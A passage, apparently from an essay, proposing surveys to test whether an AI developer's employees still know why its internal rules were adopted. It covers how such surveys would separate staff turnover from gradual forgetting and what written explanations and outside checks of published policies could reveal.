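A developer could test most of this with a survey. It would choose, say, 20 rules that are about 18 months old and whose drafters recorded their reasons at the time. Without warning employees or showing them the record, it would ask those who apply the rules why each rule exists and what alternative the drafters rejected. Someone who didn't know which employees had joined after the drafting would compare the answers with the record.

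Some reasons are easy to guess from the rule alone. Anyone can work out that a rule about hacking tests has something to do with hacking. The developer should therefore ask outsiders who have read only the rule the same questions, and measure how much better its own staff do. Questions about rejected alternatives would be the most informative, because their answers are the hardest to guess.

Asking staff to explain twenty rules would be enough to tell the main forecasts apart. If they could explain about half, the margin of error would be roughly 22 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish Lockheed's 48 percent from near-total loss and from no loss, but too large to distinguish it from the 58 percent that would remain if λ were 0.97 a month instead of 0.96.

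Including rules of different ages would show how the loss happens. If knowledge fades at a steady rate, as the production equations assume, correct answers should gradually become rarer as rules get older. If it leaves when people do, scores for rules of the same age should depend on whether any drafter is still at the company, and scores should drop after a team is dissolved. The drafter model predicts a larger drop for rules whose reasons were never written down. To test that, the company would have to reconstruct those reasons by interviewing former drafters.

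Staff who joined after the drafting are the best test of whether written records preserve the reasoning. They should be better at giving the reasons for rules with an explanation beside them than for rules whose reasons are in a separate file. If they do equally badly on both, the explanations aren't working. But companies may explain their most important rules most carefully, and people might know the reasons for those anyway. A developer could avoid this problem by choosing at random which rules get an explanation beside them and running the survey a year later.

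The remaining drafters should take the survey too. If they give the recorded reasons correctly but newcomers don't, the company is not passing knowledge on well. If the drafters also get them wrong, keeping them employed protects the reasoning less than you would expect from the retention figures.

Outsiders could run a rougher test on published policies. Whenever a developer removes or weakens a rule, outsiders could check whether the announcement gives the same purpose for the rule as the company gave when it introduced it. If organizations forget reasons when people leave, the match should be worse for rules whose drafters have left. Collecting enough cases would take years, and a company might omit a reason it remembers but finds inconvenient.
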